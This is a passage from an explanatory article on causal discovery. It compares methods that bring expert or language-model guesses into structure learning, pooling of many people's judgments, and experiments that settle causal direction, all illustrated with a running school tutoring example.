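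Ordinary PC is a better baseline than random order, because it is what an analyst would otherwise use. In simulations with 20 variables and 100 cases, gPC-Guess scored best only when the expert judged at least 70% of pairs correctly. On 100 cells from the Sachs data, its F1 score for links rose by more than 30 percentage points as the simulated expert improved, while PC-Guess gained at most about 5%. With guesses from the language model Claude Opus 4.1, gPC-Guess beat the other algorithms by roughly 10 points. The Sachs graph may have been in the model's training data, so that gain might not carry over to a new problem. When the simulated expert did worse than a coin toss, F1 fell by about 8%.

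Guess2Graph wouldn't solve the school's problem with 300 students. The misleading test holds Recommendation fixed, and Recommendation is a neighbour of Tutoring and Exam in the true graph, so the test would run even if the teacher's guess were perfect. The teacher's most reliable knowledge is that the recommendation letter comes last, and a rule based on it would prevent the test. Guess2Graph can't use that rule because it never lets the expert cancel a test, which is also what makes it safe.

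### Asking a person during the search

An expert can also answer questions as they come up, instead of guessing the whole graph beforehand. Ankan and Textor (2025) propose this in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*. Their method tests the current graph against the data to find pairs of variables that need an arrow and arrows that aren't needed. The expert decides the direction of each new arrow, and the method repeats the tests. It can also rank the missing arrows by how much each would improve the fit, so that the expert deals with the important ones first.

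In the school example, an analyst could start with no arrows and ask the teacher about the most strongly associated pairs first. These are Recommendation and each of its two causes, Tutoring and Exam, and the teacher would say that the letter comes after both. Skill and Recommendation are independent given Tutoring and Exam, so the analyst doesn't need to ask about that pair. Three more questions, one for each pair among Skill, Tutoring and Exam, would complete the diagram.

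The method exposes only some of the teacher's wrong answers. Suppose the teacher wrongly says that the letter encourages students and so affects the exam. Skill and Recommendation then remain associated given Tutoring, and the method would add a sixth arrow. An analyst should be suspicious when the diagram keeps needing more arrows. But if the teacher reverses the arrow between Skill and Tutoring, the diagram still fits with five arrows, so the fit gives no sign of the mistake.

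In Ankan and Textor's simulations, the method outperformed purely data-driven algorithms once the expert got at least two-thirds of the causal directions right. This is fairly easy for an expert who knows the order in which things happened, but hard for pairs such as anxiety and pain, where each plausibly causes the other.

When an expert has little time, the order of the questions matters. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) starts with a probability for each possible diagram, asks about the pair of variables that should be most informative, and updates the probabilities while allowing for mistaken answers. Suppose the ten diagrams left by PC are equally likely and the teacher is wrong one time in ten. If the teacher says that Tutoring affects Exam and Skill affects Tutoring, the probability of the true diagram rises from 10% to 59%. A third answer, that Skill affects Exam, raises it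 to 78%. On simulated graphs, protein data and a benchmark of human gene experiments, *Causal Preference Elicitation* reports that choosing questions this way narrowed the possibilities faster and recovered more of the directed effects.

The calculation assumes that the teacher's mistakes are independent, as do Hiremath and colleagues' proofs. But a teacher who believes that talent comes from practice would get both questions about Skill wrong for the same reason, and the program would assign a high probability to a wrong diagram.

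### Pooling algorithms and pooling people

Different algorithms often return different graphs, and Tench and Demeester use the disagreement to decide when to consult an expert. They run eight algorithms and count how many link each pair of variables, whichever way the arrow points. They accept a link that a majority find, and ask the expert whether a link is plausible if only a minority find it. They ask a separate question about the arrow's direction if fewer than 90% of the algorithms that found the link agree on it. Once they reach their limit on questions (two per variable worked best), they go with the majority.

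The simulated expert was right about 70% of links and 90% of directions, which roughly matched language models on some of the same networks. On clean data, the method had a significantly better F1 score than PC in 18 of 26 settings. It also beat the best single algorithm, chosen with hindsight, in 16 of 28. Asking the expert more questions helped the method find more true links but also added more false ones. With one question for every four variables, it found 40% of the true links, and 84% of the links it reported were real. With two questions per variable, it found 56% of the true links, and 66% of the links it reported were real. The false links arise partly because the simulated expert approves a link whenever one variable affects the other, even indirectly.

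The expert never sees a link that every algorithm missed. For example, PC and GES can both miss the link between Tutoring and Exam in data from the same 300 students, because both rely on the same weak association. The results of eight algorithms are therefore not independent. Tench and Demeester acknowledge this, and also that their method is not guaranteed to find the true graph and has been tested only on simulated categorical data.

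In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose pooling many people's knowledge instead. They argue that nobody knows all of a large system, but many people each know a part. They describe a lung specialist who knows a great deal about smoking but nothing about how travel affects the risk of tuberculosis, and a general practitioner who has an uncertain opinion on everything. A good pooling method would trust the specialist where the specialist has a view and give the practitioner's answers less weight throughout.

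To see how much people differ, they asked 20 participants about pairs of variables in Asia, a small network about lung disease. Some participants were confident about nearly every pair, while others' confidence varied a lot, and participants agreed more on some pairs than on others. This supports weighting people differently, but the weights are hard to find when nobody knows the true graph. Confidence is a poor guide because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it doesn't necessarily mean accuracy. They also cite a network of 394 variables that researchers built from the judgements of about 100 people. A network that size has 77,421 pairs, so each person would have to judge about 770 to cover every pair once.

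Pooling people's judgments works when their mistakes are independent. If 15 people are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right 95% of the time. If all 15 learned the subject from the same textbook, their combined answer may be little more accurate than one person's. Majority voting can also produce a loop that no member believes in. If three teachers put three variables in the orders A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, the majority puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, each by two votes to one.

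### Treating the output as hypotheses

In *Incorporating expert domain knowledge into causal structure discovery workflows*, Mäkelä, Melkas and colleagues (2022) argue that a researcher who doesn't trust any single algorithm's output can treat it as a list of questions to investigate. They ran PC-stable, GES and LiNGAM on measurements from a Finnish forest, including sunlight, air temperature and the exchange of carbon dioxide between trees and air. Each algorithm gave a different graph. The best-scoring graph left out the well-established effects of sunlight on temperature and carbon dioxide exchange, and showed heat rising from the forest as a cause of sunlight.

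Their workflow has five steps: state prior knowledge as probabilities, run several algorithms, choose a graph, edit it one arrow at a time while watching the score, and check it on data that the search didn't use. The last step can reveal that the graph fits noise or describes only the place or period its data came from.

In the forest example, a search program did the editing instead of a person. It reduced the distance to the graph drawn by two forest scientists from 10 to 7, or to 5 when it started from an empty graph. But the program had no prior knowledge in that test, and both edited graphs included an unrealistic new link, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of searching longer than about the effect of expertise. Simulations provide better evidence about the effect of knowledge. In them, even a little correct knowledge made the final graph depend much less on where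 the search started.

Mäkelä and colleagues don't say how to confirm a hypothesis that an algorithm suggests. When the direction of a causal link is in doubt, the most direct way to check it is an experiment.

### What an experiment adds

If the school assigned Tutoring at random, each extra unit would raise Exam by 0.30 and Recommendation by 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and leave Skill unchanged. Only one of the ten diagrams that PC left predicts changes in Exam and Recommendation but not in Skill. With about 250 students, half of them given one more unit of tutoring than the rest, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on Exam.

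Other experiments would be less informative:

| What the school randomises | What moves | Diagrams left |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Exam and Recommendation | 1 |
| Exam (by giving the teacher a random mark) | Recommendation | 2 |
| Recommendation (by forging letters) | nothing | 6 |

The school still needs its old records because randomising Tutoring removes the arrow from Skill to Tutoring. The experimental data alone wouldn't show that stronger students normally take more tutoring.

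Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) prove in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that nine experiments are enough for ten genes. Varying one gene while holding all the others fixed, for every pair and every combination of values, could take 295,245 experiments if each gene has three levels of activity. Fewer are needed because randomising a variable shows which of its links point away from it, and the same data show which of the other variables are linked to each other. After researchers randomise all but one variable, every link has at least one randomised end. In the school example, three experiments are enough, though an unlucky order (Recommendation, Exam, Tutoring) would need all three.

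The number of experiments needed falls sharply if researchers can randomise many variables at once. In 2005, the same three researchers proved that about log₂ N experiments are enough, and that the worst case needs that many. That many are enough because researchers can number the variables in binary and, in each experiment, randomise those with a 1 in a particular position. Any two variables differ in some position, so in at least one experiment one of them is randomised and the other isn't, which reveals the direction of any link between them. A thousand variables would need about ten experiments instead of 999, though each would change about half of the variables at once.

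These results assume perfect data, faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and the ability to randomise any variable. Hidden common causes generally increase the number of experiments needed. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt gives an example in which the causal structure stays undetermined even after every possible experiment. He concludes that randomised trials aren't a gold standard independent of other assumptions.

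The experiment helps the school mainly by estimating the effect of tutoring without distortion from ambitious parents. The school didn't need it to choose a diagram, because the time order had already reduced ten diagrams to one, and the experiment couldn't have changed Skill, which was measured before the tutoring. But the time order can't show whether ambitious parents influence both Tutoring and Exam. If they give the noise in the two variables a correlation of 0.17, adjusting for Skill still gives an estimated effect of 0.30, while the experiment would give 0.15.

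### Using a model that is probably wrong

Most researchers can't run the experiment that would settle their question, so they have to decide whether to use a causal diagram that may be wrong. *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (Loftus, 2024) argues that they should ask whether it is useful for a particular purpose. Engineers use classical mechanics to steer cars, although physicists know that it is false at high speeds. Loftus calls the demand for only correct models "scientific perfectionism". He objects that it leads reviewers to attack the explicit assumptions of a causal model, so researchers publish a predictive model instead and leave readers to draw the causal conclusion. He cites a review of observational studies in four leading medical journals in 2010. The researchers recommended a medical practice in 56% of the studies, and they also called for a randomised trial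 in only 14% of those.

There is a good case for the opposing demand, because errors in a predictive model usually become visible on the next batch of data, while a diagram with a reversed arrow can fit every future batch perfectly. Wasserman makes such a demand when he says that researchers must measure the confounders or run a randomised study. Economists such as Imbens similarly want a defence of every missing arrow.

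Loftus borrows the statistician John Tukey's distinction between a *conclusion*, which should rarely need revising and so needs strong evidence, and a *decision*, which is temporary and has to be made with the evidence available. Suppose tutoring is worth its cost if it raises marks by at least 0.10. The school's estimate is 0.30, and the true effect would be below 0.10 only if the parents' influence gave the two noise terms a correlation of more than about 0.22. A head teacher who finds that implausible can go ahead with tutoring even if the diagram is wrong, but a researcher who publishes 0.30 as the effect of tutoring needs much stronger evidence.

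An imperfect diagram is defensible when its user can say how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Otherwise, any diagram could be defended as pragmatic. Loftus himself sees the greatest danger in people who copy the appearance of a method without understanding it, and default settings make that easy with causal discovery. Gururaghavendran and Murray's advice that novices shouldn't run these algorithms alone addresses the same risk.

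### Four situations

To answer a single policy question with known variables, such as how tutoring affects marks, a school should draw the diagram by hand, adjust for the variables it implies, and calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the decision. A discovery algorithm adds little here because the order of the four variables is already known. If possible, the school should assign tutoring places by lottery. A small lottery can show that tutoring works but can't confirm the size of the estimated effect, because distinguishing an effect of 0.30 from one of 0.15 would take roughly a thousand students.

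The diagram is wrong if Skill and Recommendation are associated given Tutoring and Exam, or if the raffle gives an effect clearly different from the diagram's estimate of 0.30. The association might not matter, since adding an arrow from Skill to Recommendation leaves the estimate unchanged. A different effect in the raffle means something is missing from the diagram, and the school should use the raffle's figure.

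When researchers have perturbation data on thousands of genes, the algorithm should lead, because two thousand genes make almost two million pairs, too many for anyone to diagram by hand. Researchers who switch off one gene at a time learn which others respond, but not which respond directly. The algorithm is used to separate direct from indirect effects. Known biology can be added as rules that the tests can override, as in Schubert and colleagues' version of PC.

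Researchers should keep some perturbations out of the search and use the graph to predict their effects. The graph fails if its predictions are no better than those from a random graph with the same number of links, or from a list of the genes most correlated with the one switched off. Even a graph that passes this test is best used to choose the next experiments, as in the *Arabidopsis* study.

When a survey has 15 variables and there is no experiment, people and algorithms are both useful. Researchers can first sort the variables by when they happened, such as place of birth before schooling and schooling before income. Five groups of three would settle the direction of 90 of the 105 possible links. Experts should then draw their own diagram before anyone sees the algorithms' output, so that they can't adjust it to match. Next, the researchers can run PC and FCI with the time order as a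 constraint and ask the experts about the directions that remain open. The researchers should report the range of effects across all the diagrams that have not been ruled out.

Several signs would show that this is failing:

- Without the time order, the algorithm points about half of the datable arrows backwards.
- Important links come and go when the analyst resamples the data.
- FCI finds a hidden common cause exactly where the question lies.
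- The surviving diagrams give effects of opposite sign.

In the last two cases, we can't tell from the survey, but we learn which variable to measure next time.

When a team disagrees about mechanisms, each member can draw a diagram, and the team can list the pairs of variables on which the diagrams differ. Many of the differences won't change the answer. For the others, the team can look for an observation that the diagrams predict differently. If two teachers disagree about whether the letter comes before the exam, they can settle the question by testing whether Skill and Recommendation are independent given Tutoring in the existing records. If they disagree about whether tutoring builds Skill, they could assign tutoring at random and test Skill again afterwards. One diagram predicts a difference of 0.60 and the other predicts none, so about 90 students would be enough.

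The team shouldn't average its diagrams into one, because the average may describe a mechanism that no member believes in. Voting is reasonable on questions of fact where members have separate information, such as whether the school advertised tutoring to weaker students. The process is failing if nobody can name a result that would count against their own diagram, or if members redraw their diagrams to fit every result. At that point the team should publish the rival diagrams with the estimate from each, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the dispute.
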